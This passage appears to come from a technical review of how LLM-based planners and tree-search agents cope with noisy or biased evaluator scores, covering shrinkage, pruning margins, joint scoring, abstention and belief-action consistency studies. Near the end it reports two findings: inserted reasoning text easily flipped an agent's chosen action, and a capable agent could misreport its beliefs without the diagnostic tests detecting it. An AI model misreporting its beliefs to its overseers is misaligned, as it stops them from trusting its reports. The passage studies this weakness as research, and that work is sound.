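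The second score helps only if its errors really are new. Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. If $p$ is the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high, they split it into

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

where the first term measures persistent error (squared bias) and the second measures inconsistency (variance). Suppose a judge gets a pair wrong 70% of the time because its scores really do favour the incorrect solution. Averaging many scores will usually push $p$ towards 1. The inconsistency disappears, but the judge is now wrong every time. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with enough repetition, persistent error makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. A planner that asks the same model to rescore its favourite action would repeat such errors.

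Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a similar problem in statistical models that assign refugees to cities. In their simulation, no assignment could improve on random placement, but the standard method still predicted employment gains of about 60%. They also show that choosing an assignment with one dataset and evaluating it with another does not always prevent false gains, because models fitted to different data can make the same systematic errors.

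The other remedy is to shrink each score towards the average score $m$:

$$\text{adjusted score} = m + h\,(\text{score} - m)$$

With $m$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 0.5, shrinking changes a score of 0.7 to 0.6. In Hu and Tang's programs with 16 questions, shrinking removed most of the average overestimate, but the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task.

If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them preserves their order, so it corrects the estimate without changing which action ranks first. Hu and Tang also used shrinkage in a rule for deciding whether to accept a rewrite. Over whole runs, this rule did no better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. A second rule, which chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, did no better either. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which examines the same problem in randomized experiments,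 reports that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants an accurate estimate or a good choice.

### When some scores are noisier than others

Unequal noise distorts the choice. Suppose a planner has two actions under a familiar hypothesis and two under an unfamiliar one, all worth 0.5. The evaluator always scores the familiar actions at 0.5, but it independently scores each unfamiliar action at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The planner chooses an unfamiliar action unless both score 0.3, so it does so 75% of the time. If the familiar actions were worth 0.6 and scored at 0.6, the planner would make the same choices and lose 0.1 each time it chose an unfamiliar action. The evaluator's scores are correct on average under both hypotheses, so a test for offset errors would not detect the problem.

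*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of applicants are equally good, and the estimates of their quality are unbiased but noisier for one group. An employer who picks the applicants with the highest estimates and accepts fewer than half of them all will take too many from the noisier group. Accepting the same fraction of each group raises the average quality of those accepted.

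A planner can't apply this rule directly, because it takes only one action and the hypotheses may differ in real merit. But it can shrink noisy scores more than precise ones, as *SAGE* (2026) does when it estimates the gains from rewritten prompts. Suppose the true values have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 under both hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Standard deviation of errors | $h$ | Score of best leaf | Adjusted score |
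|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The unfamiliar leaf wins on its original score by a wide margin, but the familiar leaf wins after the adjustment.

A full decision table reduces the problem because it gives every action a score under the noisy hypothesis, so all actions have the same number of chances to benefit from a lucky error there.

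To set $h$ for each hypothesis, a designer needs to know how large the errors in the scores are. Rating the same leaves repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from one rating to the next. If an evaluator misjudged particular actions in the same way every time under an unfamiliar hypothesis, its ratings would agree with each other, and the designer would shrink its scores too little.

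## Search agents that correct for unreliable scores

A tree-search agent tries out sequences of actions and uses the scores to choose which ones to extend, so a low score early on may keep it from ever examining the plan that would have worked. Scoring errors can therefore do more damage here than in a planner that picks one action from a list and uses each score once.

### How scores guide a search

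The tree starts from the current situation. Each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that action leads to. The most common method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps. It follows promising actions down the tree to a node it hasn't extended yet, adds new actions there, has an evaluator score the results, and passes the scores back up to every action on the path. In the standard version, an action's value is the average of the scores below it.

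To decide which action to follow, the search adds a bonus for actions it has neglected:

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the search has visited the parent 10 times. Action *A* has a value of 0.6 after eight tries, and action *B* has a value of 0.5 after two. The bonus raises *A* to 0.87 and *B* to 1.04, so the search tries *B* next. A few scores that are too low by chance therefore don't rule out an action for good.

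The bonus also keeps many poor actions in the search, and each one uses model calls. Many agents save calls by pruning, or discarding low-scoring actions. The search never explores what follows a discarded action, so it doesn't gather the evidence that could show the score was wrong, unless it happens to reach the same situation by another route.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, give an example from Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, an evaluator scores three possible first moves:

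| Move | Numbers left | Score | Can it still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes, as (7 − 1) × 4 |

A search that keeps the best two moves throws away the only one that works.

Unreliable scores can mislead a search even without pruning. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) had agents enter data-science competitions that took 20 or more steps. One agent used LATS, a tree search in which a language model scores each partial attempt. They report that the scores became inconsistent as attempts grew longer, so the search favoured failed branches over successful ones. A second agent earned fixed rewards for stages that a program could check, such as removing all missing values from the data. In six competitions with GPT-4.1-mini, the median rate of valid entries was 35% for LATS and 70% with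 fixed rewards. LATS also cost 3.5 times as much as the two best methods. The second agent also received written explanations of failed stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

### Scoring sibling actions together

Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) built *Agent Alpha*, a tree search for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A typical task is to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. They argue that scores given separately are too unstable to distinguish similar actions, so Agent Alpha scores all the actions that share a parent in one call.

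At each node, a model proposes up to five actions, such as clicks or typed text, and a program removes near-duplicates, such as two clicks on the same button. After the agent carries out each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and describes what changed. A judge then receives all the descriptions and final screenshots together and scores each result from −1 (harmful or completely wrong) to 1 (complete or nearly so).

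The judge is told to give different scores unless the results are indistinguishable. This should prevent most of the ties that made GPT-5's picks partly random in Landesberg's study, but it may also lead the judge to score equally good actions differently.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, Agent Alpha with GPT-5.2 completed 77.29% of tasks. People complete about 72%. The best earlier system, Agent S3, which makes several full attempts and picks the best, completed 72.58%. Agent S3 had used different models for that result, so Tang and colleagues also ran both systems with GPT-5-mini. Agent Alpha then completed 64.27% and Agent S3 54.29%. They describe the computing effort as equivalent, but Agent Alpha averaged 1,117 seconds per successful task and Agent S3 averaged 313.

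They also changed one part of Agent Alpha at a time, again with GPT-5-mini:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 64.27% |
| Each action scored separately | 57.96% |
| Average score passed up the tree instead of the maximum | 45.42% |

Joint scoring adds about 6 percentage points, or 23 of roughly 360 tasks. This is also useful evidence for PCE's design, because Seo and colleagues had the evaluator rate the whole tree in one call but didn't test whether that helped. The size of the effect is uncertain because Tang and colleagues report no measure of spread. Some of the gain may also come from the instruction to give different scores.

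### Scores from different branches

Joint scoring gives the judge one standard for the actions under one parent, but the standard may differ under another parent because the judge scores those actions in a separate call.

Suppose the agent can look for the search-engine option in the settings menu or on a help page. The best next action is worth 0.6 in the menu and 0.4 on the help page. The judge ranks the actions correctly within each place, but its scores are too low in the first call and too high in the second, so the best actions get 0.5 and 0.7. The search then goes deeper into the help page. Agent Alpha's instructions limit such shifts by tying scores to levels of progress, with "significant progress" starting at 0.5, but they leave plenty of room for judgment.

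The strictness here is an offset error, and it doesn't cancel because a tree search compares single nodes from different branches, just as PCE compares single leaves.

One remedy is to include actions from other branches in the same call. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a search for explanations of how drugs affect diseases. The search scores each new path alongside a few competing paths of similar length from anywhere in the tree. These competitors could link the branches, as shared cells link DeLLMa's batches.

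In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) use an agent that answers questions by searching documents. The model scores how much the latest step improved on its parent, and a program adds this score to the parent's value. They expect this to reduce overconfidence, because a model may rate a mediocre state highly but still give a low score to a last step that added nothing. However, errors can add up along a path. If the model overrates every step by 0.05, a ten-step path is overrated by 0.5, unless its value reaches the upper limit, while a two-step path is overrated by only 0.1.

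Adding these scores to a tree search that had chosen nodes at random raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.5% to 30.9%. This gain shows that the scores contain useful information, but Li and colleagues did not compare them with ordinary scores of each state.

### Passing up the maximum

Agent Alpha values an action by the highest score below it in the search tree. This favours overestimates, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. Suppose action *A* leads to ten endings, each worth 0.3, and the judge scores each one at 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. Action *B* leads to one ending, which is worth 0.4 and scores 0.4. If the agent averages the scores, *A* comes out near 0.3 and the agent usually picks *B*. If it takes the maximum, *A* gets 0.5 unless all ten endings score low, which happens about once in a thousand times. Later low scores can't correct the mistake because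 they don't reduce the maximum.

Yet taking the maximum beat averaging by 19 percentage points. The agent needs only one sequence that works, and it can choose that one after finding it. Averaging lowers a good action's value whenever the search tries a bad action after it.

This reasoning depends on the agent controlling what happens. Tang and colleagues assume that an action on a given screen always has the same effect. A robot looking for scissors can choose which room to search but not where the scissors are. It should therefore take the maximum over its actions and the average over the hypotheses. Taking the maximum over both would mean assuming that the scissors are in the most favorable location.

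Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much effort such a search wastes on inferior actions. The proof uses average scores, but the agent uses the maximum. It also treats an action's average score as its true value, so it doesn't cover a judge with a persistent bias.

### Discarding an action only beyond a margin

PAC-CF, Qian and colleagues' method, leaves the evaluator's scores unchanged but prunes more cautiously. It discards an action only if the action's score is below the highest score by more than a safety margin.

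The simplest margin assumes that every score $s$ is within $b$ of the true value $v$. If action *A* outscores action *B* by more than $2b$, then

$$v_A \ge s_A - b > s_B + b \ge v_B$$

and *A* really is better. In the Game24 example, if scores can be off by up to 5 points, the search should discard a move only when it trails by more than 10. The third move trails by 6, so it survives. An offset that affects all the moves equally doesn't count towards $b$.

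The same rule applies to a full decision table. If every cell is within $b$ of its true value, so is every expected value, because the probabilities add up to 1. In the original scissors table, searching the kitchen leads by 0.05. The robot could be sure of that choice only if its scores were accurate to within 0.025, but one step on PCE's five-point scale is 0.2.

Qian and colleagues analyse a case with random noise as well. They assume that the evaluator's expected score for an action is always within $L$ of the true value. After $n$ scores, the average is very probably within $u(n) + L$ of the truth. More scores shrink $u(n)$ but not $L$. If each action gets $n$ scores, the search can safely discard an action whose true value is $\Delta$ below the best when

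$$4u(n) < \Delta - 4L$$

(The full condition also subtracts a small tolerance for losing an action that is nearly as good.)

With unlimited scoring, $u(n)$ disappears, and the true gap must exceed $4L$, twice the simple margin, to guarantee that the worse action can be discarded safely. Discarding is safe only when the observed gap exceeds $2L$. But bias may lower the better action's score by $L$ and raise the other's by $L$, so a true gap of $\Delta$ may appear as only $\Delta - 2L$, which exceeds $2L$ only if $\Delta > 4L$.

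If the true gap is $2L$ or less, repeated scoring may never reveal which action is better. With $L$ at 5, two actions could both average 55 indefinitely whether the first is worth 60 and the second 50, or the reverse. If the gap is between $2L$ and $4L$, the proof neither guarantees a safe decision nor rules one out.

To show that errors can persist despite repeated scoring, Qian and colleagues used 24 puzzles about finding the shortest route through 50 cities. A small model, Ministral 3 14B, scored eight possible next cities, and an exact solver identified the right one. When the right city was not the nearest, the model ranked it 5.11 on average, whether it scored each city once or 16 times. Random ranking would have done better, averaging 4.5, so the model had no useful skill at this task. The result confirms that repeated scoring can't fix such an evaluator, but it is weak evidence about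 evaluators that usually rank actions well.

### Measuring the margin

Nobody knows $L$ for a real evaluator, so Qian and colleagues set the margin from past tasks. They run the original search without PAC-CF on 60 tasks and use a checker to find which actions led to solutions. At each decision point, they measure how far the best-scoring useful action fell below the top-scoring action. They record the largest gap for each task and use the 58th smallest of the 60 gaps as the margin.

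For a new task of the same kind, the largest gap then has at least a 58/61, or 95%, chance of being within the margin. If it is, PAC-CF would keep at least one useful action at every decision point the original search reached. The guarantee holds only for the same evaluator, search program and type of task, and only where the original search found a solution. It also doesn't cover new decision points that the search reaches because PAC-CF discarded an action. In runs limited to 100 model requests, searches with PAC-CF kept a route to a solution throughout in 97.5% of Game24 cases and 99.8% of cases in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

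With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the evaluator, the margins ranged from 0 to 62.5 on a 100-point scale, with a median of 30. A planner with similar errors would often be wrong to treat a 10-point lead as decisive.

A few tasks can determine the margin. With Ministral as the evaluator, one search program had a margin of 90 in Blocksworld, which rules out almost nothing. When Qian and colleagues lowered the target from 95% to 90%, they used the 55th gap instead of the 58th, and the margin dropped to 15. At the 90% target and the largest budget, adding PAC-CF reduced Blocksworld success by an average of 7.8 percentage points across the programs, compared with 0.4 points at the 95% target.

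The main experiments used DeepSeek with five search programs. The table shows the percentage-point change in performance when PAC-CF was added. GTA is a set of tasks that require software tools.

| Tasks | Limit of 100 requests | Limit of 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Game24 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Blocksworld | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| GTA | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.1 | +0.2 |

PAC-CF also reduced the number of model requests by 6% to 9% on average. Most of the performance improvement came from one program, ToolTree, which had previously kept a fixed number of top-scoring actions. Replacing that number with a margin improved its performance by 4.4 points. Without ToolTree, the average change was +0.3 points at 100 requests and −0.9 at 500. A margin therefore seems better than a fixed number for searches that already keep only the top-scoring actions, but adding one to other searches mainly reduces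 computation somewhat.

### Declining to act when predictions disagree

When a margin leaves several actions in contention, the agent has to choose one or find out more. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a planner that sometimes does not choose an action. The planner helps security staff recover a computer network after an attack.

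At each step, a language model proposes three actions, such as isolating a database server, blocking an internet address or updating the firewall rules. It then predicts how much time the recovery would still need after each one, with time measured in further actions. The planner calculates the consistency of the predictions:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar T)^2\right)$$

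where $T_i$ is the prediction for action $i$, $\bar T$ is the average prediction, $N$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.9. Identical predictions give a consistency of 1, and widely spread ones give nearly 0. If the consistency is above 0.9, the planner takes the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it obtains feedback on that action, for instance from an expert or a test on a virtual copy of the network. The model reads the feedback and proposes three new actions.

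The threshold is very strict. Hammar and colleagues present predictions of 10, 12 and 11 as similar, but the consistency of these predictions is 0.55, so their planner would not act on them. Even 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82. If the model predicts whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three are identical, and then it picks an action at random. If the model predicts fractions, the planner can act only if the predictions lie within about 0.84 of each other.

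This is an odd test for a planner, because good predictions should differ when some actions work better than others. If blocking the attacker's address would end the incident five steps sooner than updating the firewall, an accurate model produces a wide spread of predictions and the planner declines. Hammar and colleagues cite studies in which consistency reduced errors, but consistency checks usually compare several answers to the same question, while their planner compares answers to three different questions.

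Repeating the prediction for each action would distinguish the two causes. If the model predicts 5, 12 and 20 further steps for the same action, its estimate is uncertain. If it predicts 5 every time for one action and 10 every time for another, the difference between the actions is consistent, though both estimates could still be wrong.

Predictions can also agree without being accurate. If the model has misidentified the attack, it may underestimate the recovery time by the same amount for all three actions. The predictions would still agree, because adding the same constant to all of them does not change the formula's result.

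### What the threshold guarantees

To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of proposals in which the planner's preferred action was "hallucinated", meaning it would not bring recovery closer. They chose a threshold that no more than about 5% of such sets should exceed, and they describe this as a 5% limit on the probability of hallucination.

The guarantee limits how often the planner acts when its preferred action is useless. Suppose 80 of 100 preferred actions are useless, and the planner takes 4 of those (5%) and 10 of the 20 useful ones. Then 4 of the 14 actions it takes, or 29%, are useless. The guarantee also covers only a single attempt, but the planner tries again after each refusal and may eventually accept a useless action.

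On 25 incidents from four public datasets, the planner needed an average of 12.02 actions per recovery, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The planner used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with extra training for this work, and that training and the feedback may explain much of the difference. Removing abstention, which is a better test of its effect, raised the rate of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%.

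The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, apparently per incident, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary, as one would expect if disagreement often reflects real differences between actions. Since it made only about two requests in a recovery of 12 actions, the model must usually have predicted almost the same time for all three proposals. In those cases, the planner had little reason to prefer one action over another.

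### Costs and remaining errors

Joint scoring takes little compute, because one call replaces up to five. Agent Alpha is still slow because its search runs for up to 20 rounds, in which the agent carries out actions and a model describes each result.

PAC-CF uses four scores for each action. Qian and colleagues kept the evaluator the same in both versions, so their saving of 6% to 9% doesn't account for the extra scoring needed to go from one score to four. For an agent that now scores each action once, that extra scoring would probably outweigh what the pruning saves. The designer also needs 60 tasks with checkable solutions for every combination of evaluator, search program and type of task.

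The security planner makes three predictions for every attempt, but feedback may be its largest expense because it requires an expert's time or a virtual copy of a network.

| Method | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring in Agent Alpha | Different standards for actions with the same parent | Different standards in different branches |
| Margin in PAC-CF | Loss of a good action through a moderate scoring error, even a persistent one | Wrong choices among the actions it keeps |
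| Abstention in the security planner | Actions based on conflicting predictions | Errors shared by all the predictions |

A planner that uses hypotheses could combine these methods. It could use one call per hypothesis to score all the actions, keep every action whose expected value is within a margin of the best, and gather more information if several remain. The margin would have to be measured on tasks with similar hypotheses. If the evaluator makes larger errors under unfamiliar hypotheses, a margin measured on familiar ones would be too small, and the planner would discard good actions under the unfamiliar ones.

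## Whether agents choose what their own beliefs recommend

In most of the planners described so far, the model supplies scores and a program uses them to choose the action. In many other agents, the model is given a description of the situation and names an action itself, so it could score every action by the same standard and still choose one that its scores don't favor. Researchers have looked for this failure in card games, grid worlds and medical diagnosis by comparing a model's choices with the choices its beliefs would justify.

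### Scoring a decision in poker

In poker, the hypotheses are the hands the opponent may hold, and the rules determine what each action is worth against each hand. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses such values to score about 1.2 million decisions by three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played two simple forms of poker and three other games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice, against four computer opponents.

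Kuhn poker, the simplest of the games, uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card and can bet one more chip. Suppose the agent has the queen and its opponent bets. The decision table, in chips won or lost, is:

| | Opponent has the jack | Opponent has the king |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 2 | −2 |
| Fold | −1 | −1 |

The right choice depends on how likely the jack is. Kingston and colleagues calculated such probabilities from an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In Kuhn poker, a player using such a strategy bets with the king three times as often as it bluffs with the jack, so a player who bets has the jack with probability 0.25. Calling is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as folding.

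At each decision, the model first chose an action. In a separate call that did not include this choice, it gave a probability for each hand the opponent might have. Kingston and colleagues measured the error of this stated belief as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_h |\hat b(h)-\mu(h)|$$

where $\hat b(h)$ is the stated probability of hand $h$ and $\mu(h)$ is its probability under the equilibrium strategy. The result is the amount of probability that would have to move to correct the belief. If the agent with the queen gives the jack and the king even odds, its error is 0.25.

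They also checked whether the action was a best response to the stated belief, meaning that no other action would have a higher expected value if the belief were true. If the agent states even odds, calling is worth 0 and folding −1, so it should call. Folding would go against its stated belief, even though folding is as good as calling under the correct belief.

### What the card players believed and did

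The stated beliefs were poor. The table compares them with two simple rules. One gives every possible hand the same probability. The other starts with the correct probabilities and ignores everything the opponent does.

| Model | Error of stated belief | Error with equal probabilities | Error without updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 |
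| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 |

The models closed between 0.16 and 0.29 of the gap between a uniform guess and the correct belief. They would have done better by never updating, though that rule has an advantage at the first decision of each hand, where it is correct by definition. At later decisions its error was 0.42 to 0.49, about the same as the models' 0.42 to 0.43. The models therefore seem to have learned little from what their opponents did.

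The models' actions also followed their stated beliefs only loosely. A random action is sometimes a best response, so Kingston and colleagues compared each model with the level expected by chance.

| Model | Best responses to stated belief | Chance level | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.390 | 0.361 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.09 |

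Some of these figures include games in which a model took the same action whatever it saw. OLMo never varied its action with its card in Kuhn poker, so any agreement with its beliefs there is a coincidence. In the games where actions mostly responded to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 0.19 and Mistral by 0.17, while OLMo fell 0.04 below it. Much of the repetition came from setting the temperature to zero. At a temperature of 0.2, OLMo's action in Kuhn poker always varied with the situation, but the overall results for beliefs and consistency hardly changed.

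Overall, the models' actions fit their stated beliefs and the correct beliefs about equally well. Qwen's actions beat chance by 0.18 when scored against its stated beliefs and by 0.19 when scored against the correct ones. If the models had more accurate beliefs than they reported, their actions should have fit the correct beliefs better.

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent at all. With a queen, an agent that expects a reckless bluffer should call, and an agent that expects an expert can just as well fold. A model could therefore give two sensible answers that look inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

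Many of the mismatches also made little difference to the payoff. When valued under equilibrium play, the chosen action was within 0.01 payoff units of the best one at 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker, 87% in Leduc poker, and 51% to 65% in the other games. All three models are small by current standards and none is a reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

Kingston and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by one constant and added another. This changes the scale and offset equally for every hypothesis, so an agent that follows expected value should make the same choices. In Kuhn poker, OLMo's and Mistral's choices did not change. This is not evidence of good judgment in OLMo, since its choices did not depend on its cards anyway. Qwen's mix of actions shifted by 0.12, barely more than the difference of up to 0.10 between two runs with the same payoffs.

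A model given a belief may not act on it. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents played Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. A program showed the agents how suspicious each player was, but they chose its top suspect only about 21% of the time. The researchers call this figure a lower bound on the program's influence, because an agent could also use the information to narrow its options or speak more cautiously.

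### Beliefs decoded from a model's activity

A model may have information that its answers leave out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabağ and Topcu (2026) trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. They then calculated the best response to those estimates, which earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, responding to the decoded beliefs achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with the true facts. The stated beliefs in the card games did much worse, although the models and games differ. The result doesn't show that the model could have used this information, because a probe can find facts that don't affect the model's choices.

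Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used probes to ask how much of an agent's loss comes from acting against its belief and how much comes from uncertainty. They split expected regret, the average shortfall from the best action under each hypothesis, into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_{a'} EV(a') - EV(a)}_{\text{belief-action gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_h p_h \max_{a'} v(a',h) - \max_{a'} EV(a')}_{\text{value of knowing the true state}}$$

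Here $a$ is the action the agent took. In the scissors example, searching the kitchen has an expected value of 0.50 and searching the study 0.45. A robot that knew where the scissors were would search the right room and average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. If the uncertain robot searches the study, its expected regret is 0.25. Of this, 0.05 is the belief-action gap, because the kitchen was the better choice given its beliefs. The other 0.20 is the value of knowing the true state, and the robot would still lose it by searching the kitchen. Adding a constant to one column changes neither part, but stretching a column can change either.

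### The grid world

Okcu and colleagues applied this split to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a 9-by-9 grid of walls and open cells, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid as text at every step. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the action it gave immediately with the action it gave after reasoning.

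To calculate the gap, they needed a belief and a set of values. The belief came from probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred the values from the model's behavior with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds values that make the observed actions likely. If the model usually steps towards the key, for example, the method gives higher values to cells near the key.

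| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise. In situations it had not trained on, the probe found the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% of the time after.

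That loss of precision could explain part of the fall in the gap. When a belief is spread over many states, an action that is bad in one is often good in another, so the expected values of the actions move closer together. If the robot is sure the scissors are in the kitchen, it loses 0.5 in expected value by searching the study, but at even odds it loses only 0.05. A vaguer belief can therefore shrink the gap without any change in behavior. Comparing the model's gap with that of a randomly chosen action, before and after reasoning, would show how large this effect is.

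It is also unclear whether the model itself became less certain. Its position on the grid was visible to it throughout, so the vaguer belief may mean only that the position was harder to decode with the probe after a long stretch of reasoning.

The inferred values are even less reliable. On situations left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. Because they miss more than half of the model's choices, an action that disagrees with them may mean that the model acted against its actual values or that the inferred values are wrong. The figure of 0.467 before reasoning is especially doubtful because it depends on values that predict little better than chance. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a gap of 0.2 may not represent the same loss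 in both columns.

As a control, Okcu and colleagues used a similar grid with four rooms and fitted the values to the moves of a perfect planner instead of the model's moves. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The method can therefore describe good behavior in such a grid, but it predicts the model's own moves poorly. The model may be erratic, or it may follow a rule that can't be expressed as a value for each cell.

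Some of Okcu and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on inferred values. They asked the model about its surroundings while it reasoned, tracked which move it favoured, and used a planner to identify the best moves. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it correctly answered all six questions about its surroundings. The questions covered only the walls next to the agent, the key and the door, so the model might still have misjudged the route. In the three clearest cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. But the researchers picked these examples because they were failures, so the examples show only that the contradiction can happen.

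The model's choice was also easy to change by adding to its reasoning text. Adding a sentence saying that its second choice was correct always made it switch when its confidence in the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, and made it switch in 62.5% of cases when that confidence was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. An agent's action can therefore depend heavily on a remark that contains no new evidence about any hypothesis.

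### One diagnosis, several explanations

In poker the rules set the value of each outcome, but a doctor's choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose two models both diagnose a patient as ill. The first assigns illness a 60% probability and weights a missed illness and a false alarm equally. The second assigns illness only a 30% probability but weights a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm, so it diagnoses anyone whose risk is above 20%. They make the same choice, although they differ in both beliefs and values.

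If the model also states a probability of illness for each patient, we can begin to infer its values from its choices. Suppose a model rules out illness when its stated probability is below 12.5%, diagnoses illness when it is above 50%, and defers to someone else in between. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a diagnosis at 50% has an expected loss of 0.5. The model is indifferent between diagnosing and deferring at that point, so deferring must also have a loss of 0.5. At 12.5%, it is indifferent between deferring and ruling out illness, so ruling out illness must have the same expected loss, and a missed illness has a loss of 0.5 / 0.125 = 4.

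Real models don't switch so sharply. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* therefore fits the three costs statistically, with a formula that makes actions with lower expected cost more likely. The inferred costs can still be wrong if the stated probabilities don't match what the model believes. Suppose the model stated 12.5% for patients whose risk it believed was 25%, while its stated 50% matched its belief. The calculation above would then put the cost of a missed illness at 4, when it was really 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.

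### Testing whether stated beliefs could explain the choices

Before inferring an agent's values, one can test whether any values could explain its choices, given its stated beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two such tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave four models descriptions of patients from four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The models stated a probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

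One test, called sufficiency, checks whether the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition. For example, a model might give many patients the same 30% probability of illness. If those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it diagnoses as healthy, its diagnoses contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

The other test, called monotonicity, checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. One model might diagnose more readily than another because it gives more weight to avoiding missed illnesses, but a model should not diagnose less often as its stated probability of illness rises.

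| Model | Tasks passed on sufficiency | Clearly monotonic | No clear trend | Clearly wrong direction | Extra information in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15.2% |

The last column shows how much a forecast of the patient's true condition improved, on average, when it used the model's choice as well as its stated probability. Every model failed sufficiency on every task, but the improvement was small for all except Llama. Llama was also the only model to fail monotonicity outright, on the fever task.

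A model could fail the sufficiency test just because it rounds its reports. If it reports both 26% and 34% as 30% but acts on the unrounded figures, its choices will reveal a little more than its reports. A small failure is therefore weak evidence that a model's decisions ignore its stated beliefs. Passing would not prove that the model holds the beliefs it states. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that picked its probabilities and actions at random would pass the sufficiency test, and that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs without either test detecting it.

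They also checked whether the models' probabilities followed the law of total probability on the same tasks. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. So a model that did well on Potash's test might still make choices that its probabilities can't explain.

### Which costs the choices fit

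*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* used the same four models and tasks to measure how well one set of costs describes all of a model's choices in a task. This comes close to testing for consistent values, because a model that weighed a missed illness more heavily for some patients than for others would not fit a single set of costs. The table shows how often a model's choices were best given its stated probabilities and the costs in question.

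| Model | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt includes its own probability | Costs the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
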